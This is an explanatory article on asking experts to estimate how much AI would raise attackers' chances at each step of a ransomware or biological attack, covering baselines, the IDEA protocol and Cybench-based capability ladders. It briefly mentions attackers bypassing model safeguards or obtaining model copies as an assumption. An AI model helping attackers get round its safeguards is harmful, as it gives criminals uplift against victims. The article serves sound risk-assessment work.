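# Asking experts how much AI would help at each step of an attack

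## What an uplift judgment is and why experts are asked for one

Expert elicitation of AI uplift is a method for estimating how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system would help someone carry out an attack, such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon. Assessors divide the attack into steps and ask experts two questions about each step. In a ransomware attack, for example, criminals break into an organisation's network, copy and encrypt its files, and demand money. For the break-in, assessors might describe a skilled criminal group that has no useful AI and has found a weakness in one of a small company's internet-facing systems, then ask for the probability that the group gets into the network. They would then ask for the probability if everything else stays the same but the group has full use of an AI system that reliably solves certain hard test problems.

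*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives 60% as the most likely answer to the question without AI, and 25% to 90% as the plausible range. That range is wide for one step of a common crime, partly because the data are thin. One of the paper's sources analyses known software weaknesses in detail but has no figures for how often attempts to exploit them succeed.

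An earlier pilot study gives estimates both with and without AI. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about a different step, in which a cybercrime group attacking a large corporation has to develop malware and get it running there. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts put it at 30 to 35% with the large language models of that time (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and at 40 to 65% with a model able to solve the hardest problems they saw from Cybench, a set of security puzzles for testing AI. So in their judgment, AI added 5 to 10 percentage points at that step, and a much stronger model would add 15 to 40. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers set aside the answers of two who had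 misread the question.

### The terms of the question

An *attack step* is one task that an attacker must complete for the attack to succeed. In their ransomware model, Murray and colleagues started from the 14 categories of attacker behaviour in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how intruders operate. They kept 11, dropping any category that an attacker could fail at and still succeed, or that they had already counted under another heading. For example, they dropped keeping a long-term foothold in the network because a fast group can finish without one.

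The *without-AI estimate*, or baseline, is an expert's estimate for a step when the attacker has no useful AI. The *with-AI estimate* is for the same step and attacker when an AI system of stated capability is available. Assessors often repeat the with-AI question for a series of increasingly capable systems, called a capability ladder.

*Uplift* is the change AI causes in an attacker's chance of success, speed or number of attempts. An attacker can gain in one of these respects and not in another. For example, a group that uses AI to send ten times as many fraudulent emails gains a great deal overall, even if each email is no more convincing than before. Murray and colleagues call a higher chance of success "efficacy uplift", more attacks "volume uplift", and the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims "target uplift". Questions about a step in an attack mostly concern the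 chance of success. Assessors ask separately how many attackers there would be and how often each would try.

The probability of a step is a *conditional probability*, the chance of one event given that something else is already the case. Experts estimate each step on the assumption that the attacker has completed the steps before it, so some estimates can be surprisingly high. In the ransomware model, the most likely chance of collecting the victim's sensitive files is 90%, because the attacker at this point already has an administrator's rights and can read nearly everything.

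Conditional estimates can be multiplied along the chain. For three steps A, B and C:

P(all three succeed) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The most likely values for getting into the network, running hostile code there and gaining higher privileges are 60%, 50% and 70%, which multiply to 21%. This is only a rough guide, because multiplying the most likely values does not give an exact overall estimate, so the researchers instead draw repeated samples from the whole range of each estimate. Suppose an expert misunderstands the third question and gives the chance of gaining higher privileges among all attackers, including those who never got in. The expert would answer 21% instead of 70%, and the product would drop to about 6%, because the early failures would be counted twice.

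The with-AI estimate also assumes that the attacker can use the AI. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues told their experts to assume the attacker had this access, either by bypassing the model's safeguards or by obtaining a copy of the model. The chance of getting such access is a separate quantity. If an expert lowers the with-AI estimate because the developer would probably block the request, anyone who later multiplies that estimate by the chance of access will count the same obstacle twice.

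### Why assessors cannot simply measure uplift

Uplift is a counterfactual comparison between what happens with AI and what would have happened without it. If a criminal group uses AI and gets into a network, investigators may be able to reconstruct how it did so, but they cannot observe the same group attacking the same network on the same day without AI. Comparing groups that use AI with groups that don't is a poor substitute, because they probably also differ in skill, money and choice of victim.

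Researchers also cannot settle the matter by experiment because, as Lorenz and Fritz (2026) point out in *Scalable Delphi*, nobody can run controlled experiments on real adversaries. They distinguish this sort of estimate from a forecast. A forecast resolves when, for example, the election takes place or the price rises, and one can then score the forecaster. The probability that an attacker of a certain skill succeeds against a certain target is a fact about the present that nobody observes, and it rarely resolves, so assessors have no correct answers to check their estimates against. Agreement between two panels is some comfort, but both could be wrong.

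Researchers can run an uplift trial, in which volunteers attempt a task with or without AI, usually by random assignment. Such a trial gives causal evidence about those volunteers, that task and that model. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) rank uplift trials among the most comprehensive forms of evidence, but note that they take a lot of resources and that their results apply to one model and soon become obsolete. In the Cybench scores they collected, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% by October 2025. A team that began planning a trial on the earlier model might well have published after the later one came out. Trials also can't include a model that nobody has built yet, which is often the one a developer or regulator has to decide about.

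Other kinds of evidence have their own limits. Murray and colleagues consider reports of real incidents involving AI too scarce for statistics and not necessarily informative about newer models. Trends in attack data are hard to interpret because AI capability and the threat figures are changing at the same time. Tests such as Cybench are cheap, and researchers can repeat them on every new model, but they measure what the AI can do in a test, so someone still has to judge how much that would help a criminal.

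Expert judgment fills that gap. It has long been used in other fields where the events of interest are rare or unobservable. Lorenz and Fritz cite the NUREG-1150 study of severe accident risks at five American nuclear plants, for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. The study shows that regulators have been willing to work with such estimates, but experts on AI misuse may not be as good at producing them, because reactor engineers were judging machines that changed slowly.

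### Why they ask about steps as well as the whole attack

An AI system may help a great deal with one step of an attack and hardly at all with the step that stops most attackers. An attack with two steps, whose chances of success are 90% and 20%, succeeds 18% of the time. An AI system that makes the easy step certain raises this to 20%, while one that raises the hard step from 20% to 40% doubles it to 36%. An expert who has watched a model do impressive work on the easy step could give far too high an estimate if asked only about the whole attack. Asking about each step separately guards against this, and defenders can use the answers to decide where to spend their money. Murray and colleagues use the same arithmetic to save their experts' time. In the cyber work, they do not ask for the uplift at steps where the attacker would succeed more than 85% of the time anyway, because AI could add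 little there.

Narrow questions are also easier to think about. To answer a single question about a whole attack, an expert has to weigh the attacker's skill, the defences and a dozen intermediate tasks at once, and two experts who give different answers may have had different attacks in mind. When the question covers only one step, it is easier to tell whether they disagree about the facts or understood the scenario differently.

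Murray and colleagues acknowledge that splitting an attack into steps has drawbacks. Any list of steps leaves out some of the routes that real attackers take, whereas an expert judging the overall outcome may allow for them without listing them. Experts may also imagine a different method at each step, so that the combined figure describes an attack that would not work as a whole. One can add that a fixed chain of probabilities doesn't account for how attackers and defenders respond to events. If AI made a type of attack very profitable, for example, more criminals would try it and companies would tighten their security. An expert asked about total damage can at least consider these reactions. It therefore makes sense to ask both kinds of question and examine any gap between the answers. If the step probabilities multiply to 5% and the same expert puts the whole attack at 30%, then either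 the list of steps or one of the estimates is wrong.

### The IDEA protocol

Experts who are simply asked for their opinions are prone to overconfidence and to deferring to whoever speaks first. Most structured methods for avoiding these problems descend from the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, the experts make separate estimates, see an anonymous summary of one another's figures and reasons, and then revise their estimates. The studies by Murray and his colleagues use a modified version called the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate).

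The procedure has two rounds of estimates. Each expert first studies the scenario and answers alone, with written reasons. The group then discusses the answers, especially those that are far apart, and each expert privately gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. The discussion is meant to expose ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. The organisers then combine the second-round estimates mathematically.

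For each quantity the expert gives four answers, in this order in the version that Murray and colleagues print:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. the best guess
4. how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest

An expert might give a lowest estimate of 40%, a highest of 80%, a best guess of 65% and a confidence of 70%. The last two are easy to confuse. The 65% is the share of such attempts that the expert thinks would succeed, while the 70% is how likely the expert thinks it is that the true success rate lies between 40% and 80%. The four-part form is meant to reduce overconfidence by making people consider the extremes before they settle on a single figure.

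For the easiest test problem in the pilot, Murray and colleagues published figures from seven experts. Six began with estimates between 25% and 35%, and the seventh began at 75% but moved to 30% after the discussion. The seventh expert may have corrected a misreading or simply given way to the majority. We can't tell which because the expert left no written reason, which is a fair argument for requiring one.

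Experts have to make many estimates. In the ransomware study, each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, which made 50 sets of answers, and then completed a second round.

### Knowledge of two subjects

The protocol can help people make better use of what they know, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has. A without-AI estimate requires knowing how intruders work, what defenders notice, and where attempts usually fail. A with-AI estimate also requires a sound idea of what an AI system of the stated capability could do for this attacker at this step, and few people have both kinds of knowledge.

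Recruitment figures are a rough guide to the problem. For the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Many of the others may have lacked the time, since the task required weeks of part-time work.

The pilot offers better evidence, because the organisers had invited people who knew both cybersecurity and AI, and even these experts disagreed. They worked in two groups. On the fourth of five test problems, one group's final estimates were 55% to 60%, and the other's were both 33%. The higher group reasoned that many cybercrime gangs have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such a hard problem would help them a lot. The lower group argued that real malware development is messier than the tidy, isolated test problems, and that getting good work out of a language model is itself a rare skill. Some of the gap may have arisen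 because the members of each group talked each other into a common view. But the groups disagreed about what the test result meant in practice, and neither more skill with probabilities nor more knowledge of intrusion alone would have settled that.

The shortage is probably worse for biological attacks. Cybersecurity and AI are related subjects, as Murray and colleagues observe, but biology and AI are less closely related and may have fewer experts in common. An experienced virologist may never have tried a current AI model in her own research, and an engineer who trains such models may never have grown a virus. Either can answer the with-AI question, but only by guessing about the other's field.

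## Specifying the situation without AI

Uplift is the difference between two situations, so a vague question about the situation without AI harms the estimate as much as a vague question about the situation with AI. An expert who reads "without AI" in 2026 might picture a criminal group before chatbots existed, a group today that doesn't use them, or a group that has every AI system on the market except the one being assessed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that it is often unclear whether the baseline includes current AI systems and, if so, whether it includes the company's own or only its competitors'.

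### The choice of baseline

Assessors can choose from at least four baselines. The simplest is an attacker with ordinary internet access and no language model. A second allows the attacker some AI that is too weak to matter, which is easier to reconcile with recent crime data. Assessors can also compare the new model with the best AI already on the market or with the same developer's previous model.

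Suppose a new model would give a criminal group a 40% chance of completing one step. The developer's last model was somewhat behind its competitors'. With invented figures for the rest, the choice of baseline has this effect:

| Baseline | Chance under the baseline | Chance with the new model | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet, no language model | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| AI too weak to matter | 21% | 40% | 19 points |
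| Developer's previous model | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Best AI already on the market | 35% | 40% | 5 points |

Each of these answers is valid. The release itself would add 5 points, given what the group can already get elsewhere, and a developer deciding whether to release the model has good reason to want that number. AI in total has changed this step by 20 points, which matters more to a government or the companies under attack.

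When each model is compared with the last one, the baseline rises with every release. If an attacker's chance of success goes from 20% to 25%, 30%, 35% and then 40% over four releases, each developer can truthfully report an increase of 5 percentage points, even though the attacker's chance has doubled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and notes that developers currently use a mixture of baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. Including competitors' future models in the baseline makes the problem worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

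Some thresholds depend on whether the attack would be possible without the model, so the choice of baseline can determine whether a model meets them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose critical threshold applies if its model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario. A strong model might meet that test if the baseline is the internet alone. It could not meet the test if the baseline included other models on the market and a competitor already sold one just as strong, however dangerous both models were.

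Published frameworks vary in how precisely they describe the situation without AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the leading developers' cyber thresholds and found that Google DeepMind names its comparison ("without generative AI"), while OpenAI's two cyber thresholds name none. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does name one for biological and chemical threats. Its "High" threshold concerns meaningful help to novices compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

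It seems better to keep everything at its present level and remove only the language models than to use a fixed date such as 2021 as the baseline. A fixed date gives a baseline that doesn't change, but much besides AI has changed since 2021, including ordinary software, the services people can buy and the security of their targets. An expert who compares an attacker in 2021 with one in 2026 will credit AI with some of the effect of those changes. Studies can still report the market comparison as an extra figure for those who need it.

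### Baselines that age

Murray and colleagues chose the weak-AI baseline for the cyber models they published in December 2025 with SaferAI, the research organisation where Murray works. In their baseline, attackers have either no AI or AI that cannot solve even the easiest of the test tasks used in the with-AI questions. This definition is useful because it leaves no gap between the baseline and the lowest level of AI capability in those questions.

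They had to describe that world with real data, and most of their statistics covered roughly the previous two to three years. They argue that attackers had not yet adopted AI widely in that period, and that models were weak until recently. In February 2025, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 5% of BountyBench, a test built from real software weaknesses that people had reported for a reward.

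The argument is reasonable, but the data match the baseline only loosely. They go back two to three years from December 2025, to about when ChatGPT came out, so they cover the period in which chatbots spread. GPT-4o's 12.5% on Cybench in May 2024 means it solved five of 40 tasks, presumably some of the easier ones. A criminal using GPT-4o that spring may already have had better AI than the baseline allows. It may not have helped much in practice, but the same assumption will be harder to defend for data from 2026.

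As attackers adopt AI, any figure that comes from recent attacks gradually turns into a with-AI figure. Say attackers succeed 20% of the time without AI and 40% with it, and 40% of the attackers in a dataset already use it. The observed success rate is then:

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 40% = 28%

An assessor who took 28% as the baseline would report an uplift of 12 points instead of 20. Correcting for this would require knowing how many of the attackers used AI and how much it helped them, and the second is what the study is meant to estimate.

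Older data avoids that problem but may be out of date. Murray and colleagues warn that sources more than a year old may not reflect current conditions, since ransom payments and recovery costs can change a lot from one year to the next. Criminals also change their methods. The Cl0p ransomware group, for example, used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. An expert who starts from older figures therefore has to adjust them for everything that has changed since, except AI.

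Anterola and colleagues use $500 billion a year as their "no-AI" baseline for global cybercrime damage, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. But the estimate dates from early 2026 and rests partly on surveys of victims, who would not usually know whether their attacker had used AI. It is therefore an estimate of recent cybercrime rather than of cybercrime without AI, though the resulting error may be small compared with the width of the interval.

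"Ordinary internet access" is getting harder to define. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, notes that search engines increasingly include AI and that AI writes a growing share of what they find. This is a problem for uplift trials, because participants in the internet-only groups may get AI help without asking for it. Some trials limit these groups to "2023 level online resources". Experts answering a questionnaire need a similar instruction, because an expert who pictures an attacker using a search engine today may be picturing a page with an AI answer at the top. The instruction could allow search engines but exclude AI-written summaries. It could also say whether AI-written pages, which are hard to exclude even in imagination, count as part of the internet.

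### Matching the attacker and the target

Both questions must describe the same attacker and the same victim. In the ransomware study for which Murray and colleagues recruited human experts, the attacker is a group of about ten people with around $1 million and some ability to develop its own tools. The victim has 75 to 250 employees, annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million and fairly basic security. In a related model, the same group attacks a victim with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion and better defences.

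Because AI might make the group more ambitious, an expert could easily imagine the group attacking the small company without AI and the large one with it. The two estimates might then be equal even though AI had helped a great deal. A separate question about which victims attackers choose should cover this change in ambition.

The questions should hold six things equal:

- the attacker's skill, meaning what the group could do before it touched the AI
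- its money, including whatever the AI costs
- the time it has for the attack
- the people it can hire and the tools it can buy
- the target and its defences
- what counts as success

Skill causes confusion because AI may make people more skilled. The expert should count anything the group learns from the AI as uplift, but should not assume a more skilled group at the start of the with-AI question. If the group finishes early, it can use the spare hours to improve this attack, but if it launches another one, the expert should count that under the number of attempts.

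Leaving hired help out of the scenario without AI exaggerates uplift. Real criminals buy from one another. Ransomware operators, for instance, buy access to networks that someone else has broken into. If the group without AI has to do everything itself, the uplift estimate will include work that the group could have bought for a few thousand dollars. The fair comparison is with the best the attacker could do by other means on the same budget.

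Even a detailed profile covers a range of attackers, and experts may have different ones in mind. When the ransomware panel discussed running hostile code on the victim's machines, some experts argued that AI would help the weaker groups that fit the profile and so raise the average. Others replied that an established group already has the skill. The panel also heard that eight brokers account for 80% of the network access offered for sale, and that ransomware groups are probably just as unequal.

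"Average" is ambiguous when some groups attack more often than others. Suppose nine weak groups each attack once and one strong group attacks 91 times. AI raises the weak groups' chance of success from 20% to 40% and leaves the strong group's at 80%. The average success rate rises from 26% to 44% across groups, but only from about 75% to 76% across attacks. Anyone who intends to multiply the answer by the number of attacks needs the average across attacks, so the question should specify it.

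The definition of success can also change between the estimates with and without AI. Murray and colleagues treat each step as a success or failure, although a real intruder may steal half the files, or get in but leave traces. If an expert counts stealing half the files as a failure without AI and as a success with it, the uplift comes from the change in definition. Estimates of financial losses can have the same problem. Americans reported $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the global damage estimate that Anterola and colleagues use. The global estimate also covers other countries, unreported losses, and spending on defence. Using the FBI figure as the baseline and the global estimate as the with-AI figure would show a roughly thirtyfold uplift even if AI had no effect.

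### Having AI and using it well

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that uplift usually refers to the effect of *access* to AI. People with access may still ignore the AI, ask it the wrong things or believe its mistakes. Murray and colleagues suggest the phrase "with full access to this LLM" (large language model) for their questions, which specifies what the group has but not how well the group uses it.

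The difference can be as large as the uplift. Suppose that groups who use a model well succeed 60% of the time at some step, and groups who use it badly succeed 30% of the time, the same as without it. An expert thinking of good users would answer 60%, and one who thought half the groups would use it badly would answer 45%, even though they agree about the AI and the attack. Question writers can prevent this by stating how much practice the group has had, or by asking for the average over all groups of this type that have access, including those who use it badly. The average is usually more useful for estimating risk. But good use spreads as people gain experience, so an estimate of the average may go out of date sooner than one for skilled users.

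Access to AI can even hinder an attacker. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. In the espionage scenario that Murray and colleagues modelled, expected losses fell when a top state agency used the AI of 2025. Language models stood in for human experts here, and they wrote that current AI would create friction and might mislead a highly capable team. Part of the fall was a statistical artefact, because the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline. But AI could still plausibly hinder an attacker, so the answer form should let experts put the with-AI estimate below the baseline.

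A model with safeguards and the same model without them are also different conditions. Since the with-AI estimate assumes an unrestricted model, the chance of obtaining one has to come in afterwards. Murray and colleagues leave it out for now because determined people can get round most safeguards. Anyone who adds it should multiply the uplift by it, and not the whole with-AI estimate. Take a group that succeeds 30% of the time without AI and 60% with an unrestricted model, and suppose a quarter of such groups can get one. Multiplying 60% by a quarter gives 15%, which would mean that a well-guarded model makes attackers worse off than having no model at all. In fact the other three-quarters carry on as before:

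30% + 0.25 × (60% − 30%) = 37.5%

Even this assumes that the guarded model is useless to them. If it still answers harmless-looking questions that help with the step, the experts need to estimate that case separately.

AI-enabled harm also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues set the harm from ordinary public access at 1 and scale other types of access relative to it. Restricted access is below 1, while a model that anyone can download may be above 1 because people can copy it, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

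### Two readings of "if AI could do X"

Experts can read the question "If AI could solve this test problem, how likely is it that the group would succeed?" in two ways. One expert imagines today's world with a single change, which is that the group has such an AI system. Another imagines a world where AI has advanced far enough to solve the problem and other things have probably changed too. In that world the victims may have bought better security software, the police may have better tools, and the group's rivals have the same AI. The first reading isolates what the AI does for the attacker, while the second produces a forecast that mixes the AI's effect with the effects of everything that tends to accompany it.

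The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides a good example of the second reading. Between May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts to forecast the cybercrime losses that would be reported to the FBI in two scenarios. If AI progresses slowly through 2030, it remains a capable assistant to human workers. If progress is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert expected these losses:

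| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 24% |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 43% |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 52% |

The experts expected losses in 2026 to be 24% higher if AI progress by 2030 turned out to be rapid, even though nothing AI companies achieve in 2029 can cause a theft in 2026. This difference makes sense if the experts took rapid progress as a sign of what was already under way, but not as an estimate of what a future AI system adds to a crime.

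The 52% compares rapid AI progress with slow progress, so it doesn't measure uplift over a world without AI. Even with slow progress, the experts expected losses to more than double from the nearly $21 billion reported for 2025. AI may cause some of that growth too, but the 52% excludes it because it occurs in both scenarios. The institute claims only that such scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. The forecast also reflects each expert's beliefs about defenders. Those who predicted high losses argued that AI favours attackers because old systems and human habits remain so vulnerable.

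Which reading to use depends on the decision. An insurer setting aside money for 2031 needs the forecast, with all its complications. Step estimates need the first reading, because the assessor will compare the estimates with and without AI and attribute the difference to AI. To make the first reading clear, the question can say, "Suppose this group obtained such a system tomorrow, while the company and its defences stayed as they are today." A question asking for the forecast would begin, "Suppose you learn that by 2031 AI systems of this kind are in general use."

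The first reading becomes less realistic at the highest capability levels. A criminal group could easily get a slightly better model before anyone else does, but it is harder to imagine one getting an AI system from several years in the future while every company still has the defences of 2026. Experts may switch to the second reading at these levels without noticing. If they do, their with-AI estimates will level off or even fall because they are assuming stronger defences.

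### Whether to hold defensive AI fixed

Murray and colleagues do not model defenders' responses in detail. They leave out new AI defences because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster, but they note that their models could include these defences later. They do ask experts to consider which existing defences would keep working however capable the AI became. Members of the ransomware panel brought defences into their answers. For example, some thought AI would help an intruder by speeding up the attack, and others replied that speed matters less against automated defences.

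There is a good case for holding defences fixed, because it gives the expert one less thing to guess and small companies with basic security may take years to change it. But defenders can also use a model on public sale, so an assessment that assumes only attackers use it will overstate the damage if defenders catch up. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) examines how AI affects each of seven steps of an attack, then examines how it affects defence, and only then assesses which side gains more.

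Expert panels can do something similar with a few extra questions. Suppose an attacker succeeds 30% of the time when neither side has AI, 50% when only the attacker has it, and 40% when both do. AI then adds 20 percentage points to the attacker's success rate if defences stay the same, but only 10 if the defender uses AI too. If a panel gave only the 40% figure, we couldn't tell a weak tool from a strong one that met a good defence.

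In the remaining combination, only the defender has AI. If the attacker then succeeds 15% of the time, AI raises the success rate of an attacker facing an AI-equipped defender by 25 points (15% to 40%), up from 20 before, because the attacker now needs AI just to keep up. So an assessor who holds defensive AI fixed also has to say at what level. Defenders "as they are today" already have some AI, since many security products use it, but the defenders in baseline data from two or three years ago had less. The without-AI and with-AI questions must both use the same level.

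## Stating how capable the AI is

A with-AI question also has to include a capability condition, which is a description of what the AI can do. If the question mentions only "advanced AI", one expert may think of last year's chatbot and another of a system that could run the whole attack by itself.

### Four kinds of capability condition

Assessors can name a model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, or the hardest test task the AI solves. They can give the result of a real or hypothetical uplift trial, such as "volunteers with this AI succeed 10 percentage points more often than volunteers without it". Or they can describe an ability in words, such as "the AI finds flaws in unfamiliar software as well as an experienced professional does".

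| Condition | What the expert must still infer | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Named model | What the model can do, and what that is worth to the attacker | Within months, when a stronger model appears |
| Hardest test task solved | What else such an AI could do, and how much of it would help in a real attack | When the best models solve every task, or sooner |
| Result in an uplift trial | Whether attackers would gain as much as the volunteers | With the model tested, if the result is real; later, if it is hypothetical |
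| Described ability | What the words mean in practice, and what the ability is worth to the attacker | Slowly |

An expert who has worked with a named model for months knows things about it that no score conveys. But experts have had different experiences with the same model, and its ability depends on the software around it. When Cybench first tested eight models, including GPT-4o, none solved a task without guidance that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute later gave GPT-4o and four other models its own supporting software, and each reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks that had taken people up to 32 minutes. An expert asked only about "GPT-4o" has to choose which of these two levels of ability to assume.

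Naming a test task that the AI can solve is a way to describe any model, including one that nobody has built yet. But the expert then has to infer the model's general ability from that one task, and from that ability estimate how much the model would help with the attack.

Experts given a trial result have to make only one inference, from the trial to the attack, because the trial has already measured how much the AI helps people. If the trial measured the same step the question asks about, on people much like the attackers, the condition would already contain the answer. Trial results are therefore more useful in questions about later steps or total harm.

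A condition that describes an ability can stay usable through several generations of models and tests, but it is also the easiest kind to misread. An AI that works "as well as an experienced professional" might match one on average, every time, or only when cost doesn't matter. Deciding whether a real model fits the description also takes expert judgment, as it does to some degree for all four kinds of condition. The closer a condition is to the attack, the less the expert has to infer, but the more work it takes to find out whether a particular model meets it.

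### The March 2025 pilot

SaferAI's studies describe how capable the AI is with test tasks arranged as a capability ladder. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues chose five of the 40 Cybench tasks. They wanted tasks that resembled an attacker's work, related to malware and covered a wide range of difficulty. They measured difficulty by "first solve time", the time the fastest human team took to solve the task. It ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

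For each task, the experts estimated the criminal group's chance of creating the malware, assuming that "this specific task is the hardest task that the LLM can solve". The organisers told them that the chance without AI was 25%. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read about each task and give a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise. The workshop lasted two hours. Of twenty people invited, eleven accepted, but two could not attend and two left halfway through.

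The published answers include complete series for five experts. These were their final estimates:

| First solve time of the hardest task solved | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% each | 25.5% each |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% each |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% each |
| 330 minutes | 70–75% | 38% each |

The groups' answers start close together and end more than 30 points apart. For a model that solves the hardest tasks, the pilot's headline figure is 40 to 65%, but none of the five final answers in the bottom row is in that range. The range lies between two clusters of answers, and anyone who quotes it should also mention the split.

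Group A's average falls from about 42% to 39% between the second and third tasks. One member explained that the third task looked tedious rather than creative, so an AI that could solve the second would be more useful to the attacker. That may be a fair comment on the tasks themselves, but an AI whose limit is the third task should also be able to solve the second, so it can't be less useful. The expert was judging how relevant the task was, whereas the question used the task as a marker of general ability. On the last task, a member of group B also decided after the discussion to think more about whether the task resembled a real network and less about whether it was hard.

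The wording was unclear. Participants asked whether "can solve" meant once or every time, and in one attempt or several. They also asked about the defences, the time available and how well a typical criminal group uses a language model. Some said they felt drawn to raise their answer with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

### The ladder in the ransomware study

Murray and colleagues gave a stricter definition in their later method paper. The AI solves the stated task and easier ones more than nine times in ten, but usually fails or makes mistakes on harder ones. They encourage experts to also consider what such an AI could do beyond the skills the task needs. Each quantity gets about five levels. The new definition specifies how reliable the AI is, but not how many attempts it may make at a task or what they cost.

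For the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues looked at two dozen cybersecurity tests and kept Cybench and BountyBench. Many of the others used multiple-choice questions, which are a poor guide to what an AI can do in a real network, or used a language model to mark the answers. Changing the marking model can make old scores useless for comparison.

The researchers then needed to rank the tasks by difficulty. Cybench has solve times, which are a rough guide because a task can be slow without being hard. BountyBench has no measure as good, and the size of the reward paid for finding each weakness proved unreliable, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks in four ways and combined the rankings. A cybersecurity expert separately ranked some of the tasks as a check. The researchers then chose tasks for the panel at regular intervals along the ranking, sometimes taking a neighbouring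 task instead if it added a new skill.

Six of the panel's ten quantities were probabilities of success at individual steps. The other four were the number of groups making such attacks, the attacks per group each year, the ransom, and the victim's cost of recovery. Murray and colleagues tied each quantity to one of the two tests, and some of the pairings were weak. They admit that neither test fits the step in which the intruder moves from machine to machine. They used Cybench for the chance that the victim pays, because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well the attacker could encrypt the files. They also doubt that the size of the ransom has much to do with either test. An expert can still estimate the ransom at each capability level, but the estimate will mostly come from beliefs about companies and negotiators that don't depend on the AI's capability.

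When discussing ransom payments, some experts said that the abilities of earlier models tended to rise together, so a model that was good at coding was probably also good at negotiating. Developers have since trained models more intensively on technical problems, and coding skill may now be a weaker predictor of persuasive skill. If so, a test-based condition can become outdated even while the test is still hard, because the same score no longer implies the same general ability.

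### What the nine experts answered

The panel covered only one of the nine scenarios in the study. Language models playing the part of experts made the estimates for the rest.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. One likely reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%. If the chance of getting into the network is 60% without AI, even perfect AI can raise it by at most two-thirds. The number of criminal groups has no such limit, so from a baseline of ten, one expert could answer 12 and another 100. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks became harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

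The experts' reasons suggest that the mathematical limit is only part of the explanation. On the number of groups, some argued that technical skill isn't the main barrier to entry, because a newcomer has to be accepted by an established ransomware operation. One such operation asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that newcomers could work without an established operation by using old, publicly available code. On the number of attacks, the experts broadly accepted that AI could save a lot of time, but they weren't sure that criminals would use that time for more attacks and risk drawing attention. A more precise description of the AI would not settle these disagreements, because they are about how criminals behave.

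The pattern of estimates also differed between steps. For breaking into the network, estimates were flat across the easier tasks, then jumped, then were flat again. For encrypting the files, they were flat and then rose sharply. Some experts gave almost 100% for the most capable AI, because they thought a group that had got that far with its help was very unlikely to fail. For running hostile code, the rise was smoother. Estimates tied to BountyBench generally rose faster than those tied to Cybench. That could be because BountyBench is closer to real attacks, or because the five tasks chosen from it covered a wider range of difficulty.

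Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as one might expect if they knew that their colleagues disagreed. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. So at least one expert was hardly less certain when far from the average. That expert could still be right, because the group could be mistaken.

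One expert gave the same answer at every level for one of the quantities, which can be reasonable. For example, if a company decides what to pay according to its policy and its bank balance, the attacker's AI may make no difference at any level. Each AI on the ladder can do everything the previous one could, so estimates of the AI's help should not fall from one level to the next, but they need not rise. Another expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, and may have overlooked the baseline.

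Answers that rise at every level may deserve more suspicion. The experts saw all the task descriptions at once, and Murray and colleagues suggest that this may have encouraged them to give steadily rising answers. Someone who sees five tasks in order of difficulty can easily infer that the organisers expect five different numbers. A study could test this by showing some experts one level each and comparing their answers with those of experts who saw all five. If the rise were much gentler among those who saw one level, the layout of the form would be responsible for part of the estimated uplift.

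### Placing a real model on the ladder

To use the experts' answers, an assessor has to decide which level a real model has reached. This is hard because a model can fail some tasks and still solve harder ones.

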